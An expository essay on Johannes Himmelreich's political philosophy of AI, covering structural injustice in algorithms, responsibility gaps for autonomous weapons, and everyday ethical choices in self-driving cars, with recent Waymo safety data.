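# Johannes Himmelreich on the political philosophy of AI: killer robots, self-driving cars and "democratizing AI"

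## Career, and why he treats the ethics of technology as politics

Johannes Himmelreich is a political philosopher at Syracuse University who works on artificial intelligence and how governments use it. He has written about autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and calls for the public to take part in decisions about AI. He argues that many problems usually treated as ethics of technology are problems of political philosophy, because they concern the rules and institutions that people can share even when they disagree.

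He studied philosophy and economics at Bayreuth, in Germany, and then philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, where he completed a doctorate in 2015. In his thesis, *Agency as difference-making*, he argued that groups and AI systems may be agents in the sense that responsibility requires. He then held postdoctoral posts at Humboldt University in Berlin (2015–17) and at Stanford (2017–19). According to the Maxwell School's page *Johannes Himmelreich*, he also advised two Fortune 500 companies on tech ethics during his time in Silicon Valley and worked on the ethics of autonomous systems at Apple.

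Since autumn 2019 he has taught at the Maxwell School, Syracuse's school of public affairs, where he is now an associate professor. His examples reflect this setting. In Syracuse University's profile of him, *AI Boost or Bust?*, he discusses the AI that the US Social Security Administration uses in deciding disability claims. A system that looks for fraud will sometimes flag an honest claimant and sometimes miss a cheat, and somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' page *Johannes Himmelreich*, his current book project is about constitutional governance in algorithmic administration, where public agencies hand part of their work to algorithms.

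He is also one of the seven editors of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024). Its 49 chapters cover fairness and privacy, regulation, audits, the economics of automation, and rivalry between the United States and China. Himmelreich edited two of the nine sections, one on the values behind AI governance and one on domestic policy, including disability claims, surveillance, health care and consumer finance.

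### Moral questions and political questions

Himmelreich uses the example of eating meat. Whether you should eat it is a moral question, which you answer by weighing animal suffering against whatever you think counts in favor of eating meat, and you act on the result. Whether the state should ban meat is a political question, because a ban also binds people who weighed the same considerations and reached a different conclusion. You can be quite sure that eating meat is wrong and still think a ban would be unjustified. Someone who treats politics as applied ethics will miss this, because on that view the answer to the moral question also settles whether to ban meat.

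The argument relies mainly on two concepts, value pluralism and legitimacy. Value pluralism is the fact that people hold conflicting views about what is good and right. Philosophers call it *reasonable* pluralism when the disagreement persists among people who are thinking clearly and in good faith. Legitimacy is the standing that justifies an institution's or a decision's power over people. It differs from correctness, because a court may have the standing to decide a case that it gets wrong, while a passer-by who knows the right answer has no standing to decide it.

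A question becomes political when people disagree about it but need one arrangement for everybody. People who disagree about opera don't need a common arrangement, but much technology requires one, because a car shares the road with people who never chose it or its software.

Himmelreich applies the distinction to self-driving cars in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), a short article for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American association of computer scientists. He finds that the debate relies on moral philosophy and social science, and that both are "lacking". Moral philosophers try to deduce from a moral theory how a car should behave, while social scientists ask people what they would want it to do. Himmelreich objects that the issues are "collective decisions that we make together", whereas a moral theory guides an individual deciding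 in light of what he or she has reason to value.

He argues that political philosophy contributes three concerns that this debate needs: reasonable pluralism, individual agency and legitimate authority. One of his cases, a left turn across oncoming traffic, illustrates all three. A car that waits for a large gap holds up everyone behind it, while one that takes a smaller gap saves time but adds a little risk, some of which falls on other people. The concern about pluralism is that reasonable people differ over this trade-off, so an engineer who programs in one moral theory's answer imposes it on road users who reject that theory for decent reasons.

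Individual agency is people's capacity to run their own lives. Today a driver decides how long to wait at the junction. If the manufacturer makes that decision for every passenger, passengers lose that small choice, even if the manufacturer chooses well. Authority concerns who may set the rule. Somebody has to set it, but being correct about left turns does not give a company the right to do so.

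More thorough moral reasoning could not supply all this. Even if an engineer reasoned flawlessly and reached the true moral view about risk on the roads, other road users would still disagree, would still have lost a choice, and could still ask who put the engineer in charge. A survey would not be enough either, because it can show what most respondents prefer but not whether the majority's preference may bind the rest.

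The claim is more modest than the title suggests. Himmelreich wants political philosophy to "supplement" the other two approaches, and he does not claim that politics is free of moral judgment. That claim would be hard to defend, because the demand that power be justified is itself a moral demand. His practical conclusion in 2020 was that corporations should "democratize" their decisions about basic goods. Three years later he published a paper against "democratizing AI", so his view of what legitimacy requires either changed or became more exact.

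Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, had already made this complaint, arguing that the ethics of technology should begin by asking which moral communities will make the decisive judgments. In a passage that The Frailest Thing's *Token Ethicists and Non-existent Moral Communities* (2019) quotes, he called this a question about "politics and political philosophy". He also doubted that the "we" of much writing on technology refers to any community that exists. The same doubt can be raised about Himmelreich's "we" in "decisions that we make together". Others have since made the demand more sharply. Mühlhoff (2025), for example, wants AI ethics to ally itself with critical theories as well as social philosophy.

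### Structural injustice

Pluralism explains why nobody's moral theory may settle these matters alone, but not what is wrong with an arrangement in which everyone acts in good faith and the same people keep losing. Himmelreich turned to the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice to explain that, meaning unjust disadvantage that social arrangements produce, often without any one wrongdoer. He and Désirée Lim, a philosopher at Pennsylvania State University, developed the idea for AI in a chapter of the Oxford handbook.

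Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice* (2022), start from a hospital algorithm. American hospitals use such programs to find patients with chronic and complex conditions and invite them into special outpatient care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that one of these algorithms passed over Black patients who were as ill as the white patients it selected. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it picked out, and would have made up more than 46% had it tracked illness properly. (Himmelreich and Lim word this loosely, as shares of all Black patients.)

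The algorithm gave each patient a risk score that accurately forecast medical costs. Black and white patients with the same score had the same average spending. But the algorithm's designers had used cost as a stand-in for illness, and the US health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients at every level of need. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

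Himmelreich and Lim consider several hypotheses for why the system spends less on Black patients. Medical staff who are not consciously racist may still respond less to Black patients because they have absorbed stereotypes about them. In many parts of the country, white patients live closer to medical care. Black Americans also trust the medical system less, which people often trace to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Himmelreich and Lim reject the study as a direct explanation because too few Black Americans know about it, and look instead to prevailing stories and expectations about medicine.

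These hypotheses all point to features of a society, namely its habits of thought, its geography and its unwritten rules. They form the explanatory part of the theory, which Himmelreich and Lim insist is ordinary social science. Young's own example is a single mother called Sandy, who has to leave her home when a developer buys the building. She cannot afford to live near her job, so she spends her savings on a car and finds a flat 45 minutes away. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She and her children face homelessness, even though everyone she dealt with may have been decent and law-abiding.

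This does not yet show that Sandy's situation is unjust, since plenty of bad luck is not. The evaluative part of the theory has to come from a theory of justice. For Himmelreich and Lim, the test is whether those who hold power over people can justify it to them. If no one could give a Black man who runs a higher risk of police violence a good reason to accept the arrangement that exposes him to that risk, the arrangement is illegitimate.

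Two further features of the theory matter for AI. First, it is forward-looking, in that it separates what first caused a disadvantage from what maintains it now, and holds that reform should aim at the latter. Second, it recognizes that disadvantages accumulate. One missed invitation to an outpatient program may make little difference to a patient's health, but it adds to the disadvantages of a longer drive to the clinic and a less attentive doctor.

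Himmelreich and Lim think that a simpler method, adding up harms and benefits, misses too much. Advertising that sells Black neighborhoods in New York to white tourists as edgy destinations feeds a stereotype, even though it may harm no identifiable person and a Black owner who lets out a flat may even profit. People can also be wronged by something that benefits them, as when an employer secretly tracks its workers' diet and exercise and serves them healthier lunches as a result. Any tally also needs a rule for adding up. In a case Himmelreich and Lim borrow from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rescuing a man from an hour of agony in a television station would interrupt a football broadcast. Any answer to whether enough disappointed fans could outweigh him relies on a contested theory of value, so this method doesn't avoid pluralism.

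They think lists of values do no better. A professional association can adopt a code but lacks the means to put it into practice, and one of their examples is the association that published Himmelreich's 2020 article. When several parties hold competing values, writing the values down doesn't resolve the conflict. A list that everyone could sign would probably be too bland to guide a decision.

Even fairness, the value that AI developers most often try to measure, is difficult to apply. Fairness means treating like cases alike. But if one applicant has lower test scores than another because she went to worse schools, you cannot tell whether the two are alike without first working out which differences would remain in a just society. Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly concludes that algorithmic fairness, as researchers currently define its scope, leaves out structural injustice.

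The objection to relying on harms and benefits also applies in part to theories of justice, which are contested as well. A libertarian and a follower of John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, could easily disagree about Sandy. Himmelreich and Lim answer that theories of justice at least begin from disagreement and look for terms on which people can get along in spite of it. This is an advantage in what the theories aim to do, but it does not show that any particular theory finds such terms. Himmelreich and Lim also admit that they assume Sandy's situation is an injustice.

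### Who has to act

Himmelreich and Lim argue that structural injustice can give companies and individuals, as well as the state, a duty to help put things right even if nobody did wrong. Large technology companies shape people's prospects too much for the state to carry the whole duty. And concluding that nobody is responsible because nobody is to blame confuses two kinds of responsibility. If you spill water on a friend's laptop by pure accident, you are not to blame, but you may still owe the repair. Philosophers call being to blame attributive responsibility and having something to do substantive responsibility. Structural injustice, on this account, mainly calls for substantive responsibility. A hospital, a software vendor or a single engineer can have it, and the duty is heavier for those who contributed more or have more power to change things.

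The political philosopher Maeve McKeown raises a strong objection to this view, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies it to the tests that developers use to rank AI systems. McKeown argues that some structural injustice is avoidable, because powerful agents could change the structure but don't, and some is deliberate, because powerful agents maintain the structure for their own gain. McKeown holds them morally responsible in both cases. McKeown counts homelessness as avoidable, which puts Young's central example in doubt. Sandy's landlords may be blameless, but on McKeown's account a government that could house her and doesn't is morally responsible. The same question arises for the hospital algorithm, whose designers chose cost as the measure of illness. A vendor who kept that measure after learning of the bias could hardly blame the structure of society.

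In a footnote, Himmelreich and Lim allow that some agents may be blameworthy for the injustices in which they are involved. They are right, but this creates a difficulty for their view. If some of the powerful are to blame, someone has to work out which ones and for what, and a structural explanation of the harm does not settle that.

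## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people

An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack, makes it even harder to tell who is to blame. Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone comes across a column of enemy soldiers who have signaled that they want to surrender, misclassifies them as legitimate targets and bombs them. A human pilot who made that decision would probably be responsible. But no human chose to bomb these soldiers, and the drone is a machine, so it can seem that nobody is responsible.

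In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich argues that the commander had enough control to be responsible. He treats this as a moral question about one person rather than a political question about shared rules. A similar case may already have happened. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), Oimann's survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons systems, cites a report by UN experts on Libya that a Kargu-2 drone may have attacked retreating soldiers without a data link to its operator.

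### The argument by elimination

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines in general. Normally, Matthias explains, a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who runs it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This division no longer works when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

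Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a weapon that knowingly and deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. He then rules out everyone who might be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a system that learns will make choices that they could neither predict nor control. He compares them to the parents of grown children. The commander's orders influence what the weapon does but don't determine it. The weapon itself can't be responsible, because we would have to be able to punish it, and nobody can punish a machine that doesn't suffer.

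Sparrow adds the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society is unlikely to give up learning machines.

Himmelreich discusses the commander and sets aside programmers, politicians and other candidates for responsibility. The argument that the commander is not responsible relies on the principle that responsibility requires control. Himmelreich accepts this principle for the sake of argument but denies that the commander lacks control. He also gives the first precise definition of a responsibility gap that he knows of. He calls something a merely minimal agent if it can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be morally responsible. There is a responsibility gap when a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had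 done the same would have been responsible.

The condition about agents excludes floods and landslides but, as Himmelreich admits in a footnote, not animals, so a bear that kills a hiker would also produce a gap. Few people find that troubling in the same way, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that gaps are a problem as such. He still assumes that they are a problem in the case of weapons.

### What the commander controls

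Himmelreich calls his notion of control *robust tracking control*. You have control over whether an outcome occurs if there is an order you can give such that:

- if you gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if you did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Making an outcome more likely is not enough to control it. But you can control an outcome you did not intend, and the outcome can be a broad one, such as "either this happens or that happens". The definition describes one way to have control and leaves open whether there are others.

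In a case Himmelreich calls Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a compound at a specific time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it bombs the compound if and only if she gives the order, so she controls the bombing even though a machine carries it out. This is enough to refute the general claim that commanders have no control over what autonomous weapons do.

Command 2 is closer to the original case. The commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it. The weapon finds a target that it must attack at once or not at all, and bombs it. This time the target is legitimate. Himmelreich calls the bombing of this target a *particular outcome*. The commander doesn't control it, because in similar situations the same order would have led the weapon to bomb a different target, or none. She does control a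 *probabilistic outcome*, that the weapon goes out and bombs some target or none, because it might bomb something if she gives the order and won't if she doesn't.

Some invented numbers may help. Suppose that on each patrol a drone has a 2 percent chance of misidentifying a target and bombing people it should have spared. In 98 out of 100 similar situations the commander's order leads to no wrongful bombing, so she doesn't control whether one occurs. She controls whether there is a 2 percent chance of one or no chance at all. If she orders 50 patrols, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful bombing is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Even then she lacks control over whether it happens, because the definition requires it to happen in every similar situation. But she could hardly claim to be surprised. (A real drone would not have a single error rate. According to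 *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and a given user, so a figure from open desert would be a poor guide to a town.)

### Responsible for what?

You might object that the commander is responsible for the bombing of these soldiers, and not just for something as abstract as "some target or none". Himmelreich answers by setting out three claims that cannot all be true:

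- The commander does not control the particular outcome.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the particular outcome.

He points out that philosophers have rejected each of these, and that each rejection offers a way to avoid the responsibility gap. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a weaker notion of control, on which the commander does seem to control the particular bombing. Others deny that responsibility requires control. Some of them think you can be responsible for an outcome even when it is a matter of luck. Some think you are responsible for whatever reflects your judgments and attitudes, and others trace responsibility to an earlier choice, as with a drunk driver who could not have braked in time but chose to drink.

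Himmelreich keeps the control requirement and his own demanding definition of control, but rejects the claim that the commander is responsible for the particular outcome. He thinks it is intuitively clear that she has something to answer for, but much less clear what that is. In his view, she is responsible for the risk she took by giving the order.

Two further cases support this. In Random Killing, a killer has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. He controls whether one of them dies but not which, yet he is obviously responsible. But the killer had bad intentions, while the military commander may have had good ones. Failed Rescue removes that difference. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, everyone knows the attempt is risky, and the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander may not be to blame, but still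 has to answer for taking the risk, and perhaps apologize. Philosophers call this form of responsibility *answerability*, the obligation to explain and justify what you did.

These cases show that neither bad luck nor good intentions cancel responsibility. They are less effective against Sparrow, who is worried about a weapon that really makes its own choices, because neither involves a second agent who chooses the victim. Sparrow already grants that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, and that the officer remains responsible for the decision to fire. He could accept both cases, and perhaps even Himmelreich's verdict on the surrendering soldiers, since the drone bombs them by mistake.

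Himmelreich replies that the commander also takes the risk that the weapon will form a bad intention. This is plausible, and Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers supports it. Sparrow argues that children can act without being fully responsible, and that the officers who order them into battle don't control them. But an officer who sends out armed children is surely responsible for sending them.

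A critic could also concede that the commander had control but argue that she could not have foreseen the harm. Himmelreich answers that any commander knows that neither humans nor machines are perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Armies test new weapons, so she would probably also have an estimate of how often this one fails. He adds that we can expect more foresight from people when the stakes are high and when their job is to make decisions that affect others.

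Himmelreich admits that this is not conclusive. Matthias's elevator example suggests one difficulty. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, the error rate measured in tests may no longer hold six months later. The commander would still know that the weapon could go wrong, but not how likely that was. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk.

### Whether control over a risk is enough

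Taken literally, "the drone bombs some target or none" is true whatever the commander does, even if the drone never leaves the hangar, so she can't control whether it is true. Himmelreich avoids this problem by specifying that the drone is out on its mission in both the particular and the probabilistic outcome. But "the drone goes out and bombs some target or none" is true if and only if the drone goes out. Control over the probabilistic outcome is therefore just control over whether to deploy the weapon, and Sparrow never denied that commanders have that.

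Himmelreich adds that deploying the weapon imposes a risk. This matters morally, but his definition of control leaves out the probabilities that determine the size of the risk. A commander who deploys a drone that errs on 2 percent of patrols has the same kind of control as one who deploys a drone that errs on 20 percent, but the second commander has far more to answer for.

Others argue more directly from the decision to deploy. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) holds that the commander has control because she could choose whether to activate the weapon, and that we can morally blame her for what follows. Unlike Himmelreich, it denies that an AI system is an agent. Wood, in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thinks some human is almost always responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. This goes further than Himmelreich, who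 holds the commander responsible only for the risk.

Himmelreich's restraint causes a problem for his own definition of a responsibility gap. If the commander is not responsible for the particular outcome, then this case is a gap by that definition, because a merely minimal agent bombed these soldiers, nobody is responsible for bombing them, and a human who had done it would have been. Himmelreich does suggest that it may still be true that someone "is responsible for" a particular death when the responsibility is grounded in control over a risk. He could also say that a gap is troubling only if there is nobody to hold responsible, and that here there is somebody, but the case would still be a gap by his definition.

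Whether it is harmless depends on what people want from the person they hold responsible. Sparrow writes that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. The commander can tell them why she sent the drone, what she knew about its error rate and why she thought the patrol was worth the risk. She can't tell them why it bombed this column, because she didn't make that decision.

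Relatives who want someone to blame may get even less. Himmelreich thinks a negligent or reckless commander is blameworthy, but he leaves the general conditions for blame open and stresses that control is only a partial ground of responsibility. Oimann calls cases in which nobody acted intentionally or carelessly "hard cases". In these cases, relatives can get an explanation under Himmelreich's argument, and perhaps an apology, but not someone to blame.

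That may be the right result, since it would be unfair to blame a commander just because someone must be blamed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls this danger a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a system is blamed for the wider system's failures. It also distinguishes culpability gaps, where nobody is to blame, from accountability gaps, where nobody can explain why something happened. Himmelreich's argument helps mainly with accountability gaps.

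Recent writing is divided over whether commanders can fill even that role. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that decisions are spread across developers, operators and the machine, so no single actor can definitively be responsible. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology. If so, an army could do much to close the gap by naming an officer who must answer for each deployment. That might not make the officer legally responsible, however, because command responsibility requires "effective control" over subordinates. *Why Command Responsibility May Not Be a Solution* (2023) examines whether commanders can have such control over machines.

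### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven also think that autonomy and human responsibility can go together, but they require more of the machine. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

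An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was actually detecting snow in the background. A drone that recognized uniforms but not raised hands would have a similar defect, so it would not be under meaningful human control. On Himmelreich's account, the commander who sends it out still controls the risk.

Himmelreich calls Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account morally demanding, especially for the weapon, and his own "modally demanding", especially for the commander, because the outcome has to follow her order across many possible situations. His standard is easier to meet than this suggests, since he applies it to a broad outcome. Their account is useful for giving engineers a design requirement, and his for identifying someone who is responsible even if the engineers built the weapon badly.

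*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the idea of control altogether. It argues that control conflicts with autonomy even in human teams, where subordinate commanders need freedom to act. This fits the broader aim of Himmelreich's 2019 paper, to show that people can be responsible because they are in command.

### Organizations and committees

Command also matters in organizations, which Himmelreich had already discussed alongside AI systems in his doctoral thesis. He considers groups plausible examples of merely minimal agents, so a company or a ministry could create a responsibility gap just as a drone could. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, argue that certain groups can themselves be responsible, which would close the gap even if no member is responsible.

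In *Agency and Embodiment* (*Ratio*, 2018), Himmelreich classified actions that agents do not perform through their own bodies. One example is the bombing in Command 1. Himmelreich suggests that the commander is in some sense the agent of the bombing, although she doesn't carry it out.

Robust tracking control is difficult to apply to real organizations, however, because Himmelreich assumes an idealized army in which no two officers at the same level have overlapping areas of command. Suppose instead that five officers vote on whether to send the drone, three votes are enough, and all five vote yes. No single officer could have stopped it by voting no, so none of them had robust tracking control. They may have had control in some other sense, but his argument gives no reason to hold any of them responsible.

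Himmelreich lists collective decision-making among the questions he leaves unanswered. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on collectives of humans and AI agents, divides the debate into fatalists, who think the gap cannot be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it. Himmelreich's argument supports the deflationists when one commander gives one order, but supports them much less when a committee decides.

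### Choosing a concept of responsibility

Himmelreich and the philosopher Sebastian Köhler later argued, in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* (2022), that whether there are responsibility gaps depends on what we mean by responsibility. Gaps seem unavoidable if responsibility requires a strong form of control, which the machine's own agency undermines, but they may disappear if it requires only something like supervision. The two sides of the dispute have been using different conceptions of responsibility, so more facts about drones would not settle their disagreement.

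Conceptual engineering means asking which conception we ought to use, given what we need the concept for. Himmelreich and Köhler list six functions of responsibility. We use it to keep a moral record of how people have behaved, identify who has to explain what happened, teach and communicate moral norms, decide what people deserve, give them incentives, and settle who pays compensation.

They then compare the conception that Matthias and Sparrow use with Sven Nyholm's, on which humans are responsible for what robots do because humans initiate, supervise and manage the collaboration. For most of the functions, supervision seems enough. Parents may have to answer for what their small children do without fully controlling them. In some countries you have to pay if your tree falls on a neighbor's car in a storm. Holding the supervisor responsible for a machine's behavior is a useful incentive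 if the supervisor can retrain it.

Desert is the hardest function to satisfy. Himmelreich and Köhler imagine an adult who starts a bank robbery and leaves most of it to a child, who then badly hurts a bystander. The adult deserves blame despite lacking strong control over the child. The same is true of someone who presses a button that does nothing except create a small risk of death, if a person then dies. But neither had a good reason to act, so we can't infer from these examples what a commander deserves when a well-tested drone she sent on a justified patrol kills the wrong people. Himmelreich and Köhler add that if supervision isn't enough for desert, we could revise our conception of desert too.

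This is the weakest part of their proposal. They favor a conception of responsibility because it produces no gaps, which is reasonable if it serves the functions of responsibility equally well. But if nobody deserves punishment under our present idea of desert, changing that idea so that the commander deserves it would bring back the injustice to officers that Sparrow warned about. Under the 2019 argument, the commander must explain to the families why she took the risk. This doesn't require changing our idea of desert, because she can owe them an explanation even if she deserves no punishment.

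## Self-driving cars: why crosswalks matter more than trolley cases

Like the commander who sends out a drone, the maker of a self-driving car uses a machine that puts other people at risk. But much of the debate about these cars has been about a dilemma in which a car is approaching a tunnel and a person suddenly appears in its path. The car can either run the person over or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

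In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Himmelreich argues that everyday situations, such as a left turn or a crosswalk with poor visibility, raise ethical questions that are just as real as those in trolley cases and much easier to overlook. He warns against treating trolley cases as the central problem.

### What trolley cases are good for

Himmelreich calls a choice a trolley case if it meets three conditions:

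- a collision is imminent and unavoidable,
- the agent can choose who suffers the harm, and
- the agent knows for certain what each option will lead to.

Trolley cases are named after a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, you can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people would pull the lever but not push the person. The trolley *problem* is to explain this difference, and Himmelreich distinguishes it from the individual cases.

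He grants that trolley cases have four uses. Philosophers compare pairs of them to find out which differences matter morally. Psychologists change one detail at a time in experiments to see how people's judgments shift. Teachers use them because students find them gripping. They also illustrate a social dilemma. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016 that people want self-driving cars to be ethical, except the ones they ride in. This dilemma could delay a technology that would make the roads safer.

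### Why they are a poor guide to driving

Himmelreich's first worry about trolley cases is that when a collision is unavoidable, the car can rarely still control whom it hits. If failed systems prevent the car from avoiding a collision, they probably also prevent it from steering toward one victim rather than another. If the car is working and a pedestrian steps out, much depends on the car's speed.

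At low speed, a self-driving car has time to steer into a wall instead of a pedestrian. But hitting the wall might only injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might kill them, so the two harms are not equal. Someone who says that the car should hit the wall may think that passengers ought to bear the risk, or just that an injury is better than a death. At high speed, hitting the wall would kill the passenger too, but the car would probably have too little time to respond.

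Himmelreich says only that the conditions might be incompatible, because the answer depends on engineering. Even so, the argument is weaker than it looks. His definition doesn't require equal harms, so the low-speed case is still a trolley case. The conditions also seem to conflict partly because the passenger is one of the possible victims. If two pedestrians stepped out instead, one slightly to the left and one to the right, the car could face a choice between two equal harms, because a car can kill a pedestrian at speeds at which it can still steer.

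Another worry is that trolley cases suggest somebody writes the car's decision in advance, as an explicit rule. Many engineers instead let a car learn its behavior from examples, often with a neural network, so nobody writes a rule about whom to hit. The choice between these methods is itself an ethical one, partly because an explicit rule is easier to change later and learned behavior can be hard to explain. Trolley cases don't help with that choice, although engineers could still use them in a simulator to check what a trained car does.

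Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases call for an individual's moral answer, when people who disagree need a political one. He repeated this objection in 2020.

Himmelreich's last worry is that even if everyone agreed about the tunnel, this would not tell us much about driving. The answer might change if the pedestrian were a child, or had crossed against a red light. On a real road, it is also never certain that a collision is unavoidable, or what will happen if the car swerves. A rule against killing an innocent person is clear when the death is certain, but every car journey has some tiny chance of killing someone. Unless the rule forbids driving altogether, it must allow some chance of death, and we need to know how much. The legal scholar Barbara Fried concluded that none of the principles from decades of work on trolley cases can handle ordinary risk.

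Himmelreich also doesn't trust our intuitions about trolley cases, because people judge best in familiar situations and few of us have ever had to choose between certain deaths.

### One crosswalk

A car approaching a crosswalk where a parked van hides the curb should obviously slow down. A human driver judges how much by feel, but an engineer has to specify it, and the right amount depends on whether there is a car close behind and how likely pedestrians are in that neighborhood at that hour. Himmelreich calls this problem the *challenge of specificity*.

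Copying human drivers doesn't settle how a self-driving car should behave at a crosswalk. How readily drivers yield varies from place to place and, studies have found, with the age, race and income of the people waiting to cross. A car that learned from human drivers would reproduce their prejudices. Pedestrians may also be more likely to step out in front of a self-driving car because they know it will stop.

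The *challenge of scale* is that a small decision by one driver becomes a policy when the same software runs in every car. The driverless taxi company Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each ride passes ten such crosswalks, and that approaching each one a little faster saves two seconds but adds a one-in-100-million chance of hitting someone. For a human driver who passed ten a day, the added risk would be about one in 27,000 per year. Waymo's cars would pass about 260 million a year, so the faster approach would save about 144,000 hours and hit two or three more people a year.

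Whether that is worth it is not a purely technical question. Safety also competes with other values. Hard braking and acceleration increase emissions, noise and wear. Someone would have to decide whether passengers may pay for a faster setting when they are late. If self-driving cars yield reliably, a city might let pedestrians cross anywhere, but it would then have to decide whether they must signal first.

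Even making cars as safe as possible involves choosing between values. Different manufacturers may find different partial solutions, and the safest car might combine them. Regulators could allow only the safest cars, which limits economic freedom. They could make companies share data, which would somewhat weaken privacy and intellectual property protections. Or they could leave the choice to buyers, who also care about things other than safety.

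Himmelreich borrows an argument about liability from the legal scholar Bryan Casey. In the United States, the damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependents lose. If a death costs a manufacturer $4 million in a rich district and $1 million in a poor one, the manufacturer can accept four times the risk of a fatal crash in the poor district and still have the same expected cost per mile in both. Himmelreich gives no evidence that any company has acted on this incentive. But it could create a structural injustice, because pedestrians in poor areas would be in more danger even if nobody wished them harm.

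The remedy isn't obvious either. If courts ignored lost income only when a self-driving car was involved, a family's compensation would depend on whether a human had been driving.

### The dilemmas that remain

A defender of trolley cases can reply that rare dilemmas still happen. According to Waymo, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. If a real dilemma came up only once in ten billion miles, there would still be 320 a year. A car has to do something in each of them, and even braking in a straight line determines who gets hit.

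Himmelreich already accepts this. In a footnote he declines to argue from rarity, because rare situations are sure to occur in the long run and manufacturers have to prepare for them. He concludes that trolley cases have an important place, but that we shouldn't overstate their importance relative to mundane situations. The reply shows that someone must decide what cars do in a dilemma, but he never denied that. To refute him, a critic would have to show that dilemmas account for a large share of the harm, or that studying them helps with ordinary risk after all.

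### Driverless cars in 2026

Himmelreich wrote the paper before driverless taxis were common, so he didn't have the evidence we have now. That evidence bears on his argument, though he might interpret it differently.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169.

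Intersection and rear-end crashes make up more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. This supports Himmelreich's view that mundane situations matter a great deal, although the figures don't show how many crashes involved a dilemma.

These figures come from Waymo itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large gain. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) breaks the study's results down by city. In San Francisco the crash rate was only 35 percent lower, whereas Waymo's own figures show a 90 percent drop in injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different miles and probably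 count different crashes, so both may be right, but a regulator who wanted one number for safety would have to choose between them.

Neither number is enough to judge whether Waymo has struck the right balance at crosswalks, because a crash rate measures safety but not how long the cars held up other traffic.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. On November 5, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The 82 percent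 figure can't be used to defend Waymo's safety on freeways, because the company's comparison with human drivers leaves them out.

None of this resembles a trolley case, because no collision was unavoidable and no car had to choose a victim. The closure on Route 101 also shows the challenge of scale, since three cars made the same mistake there. In June, after similar incidents, Waymo had reported that its cars entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times.

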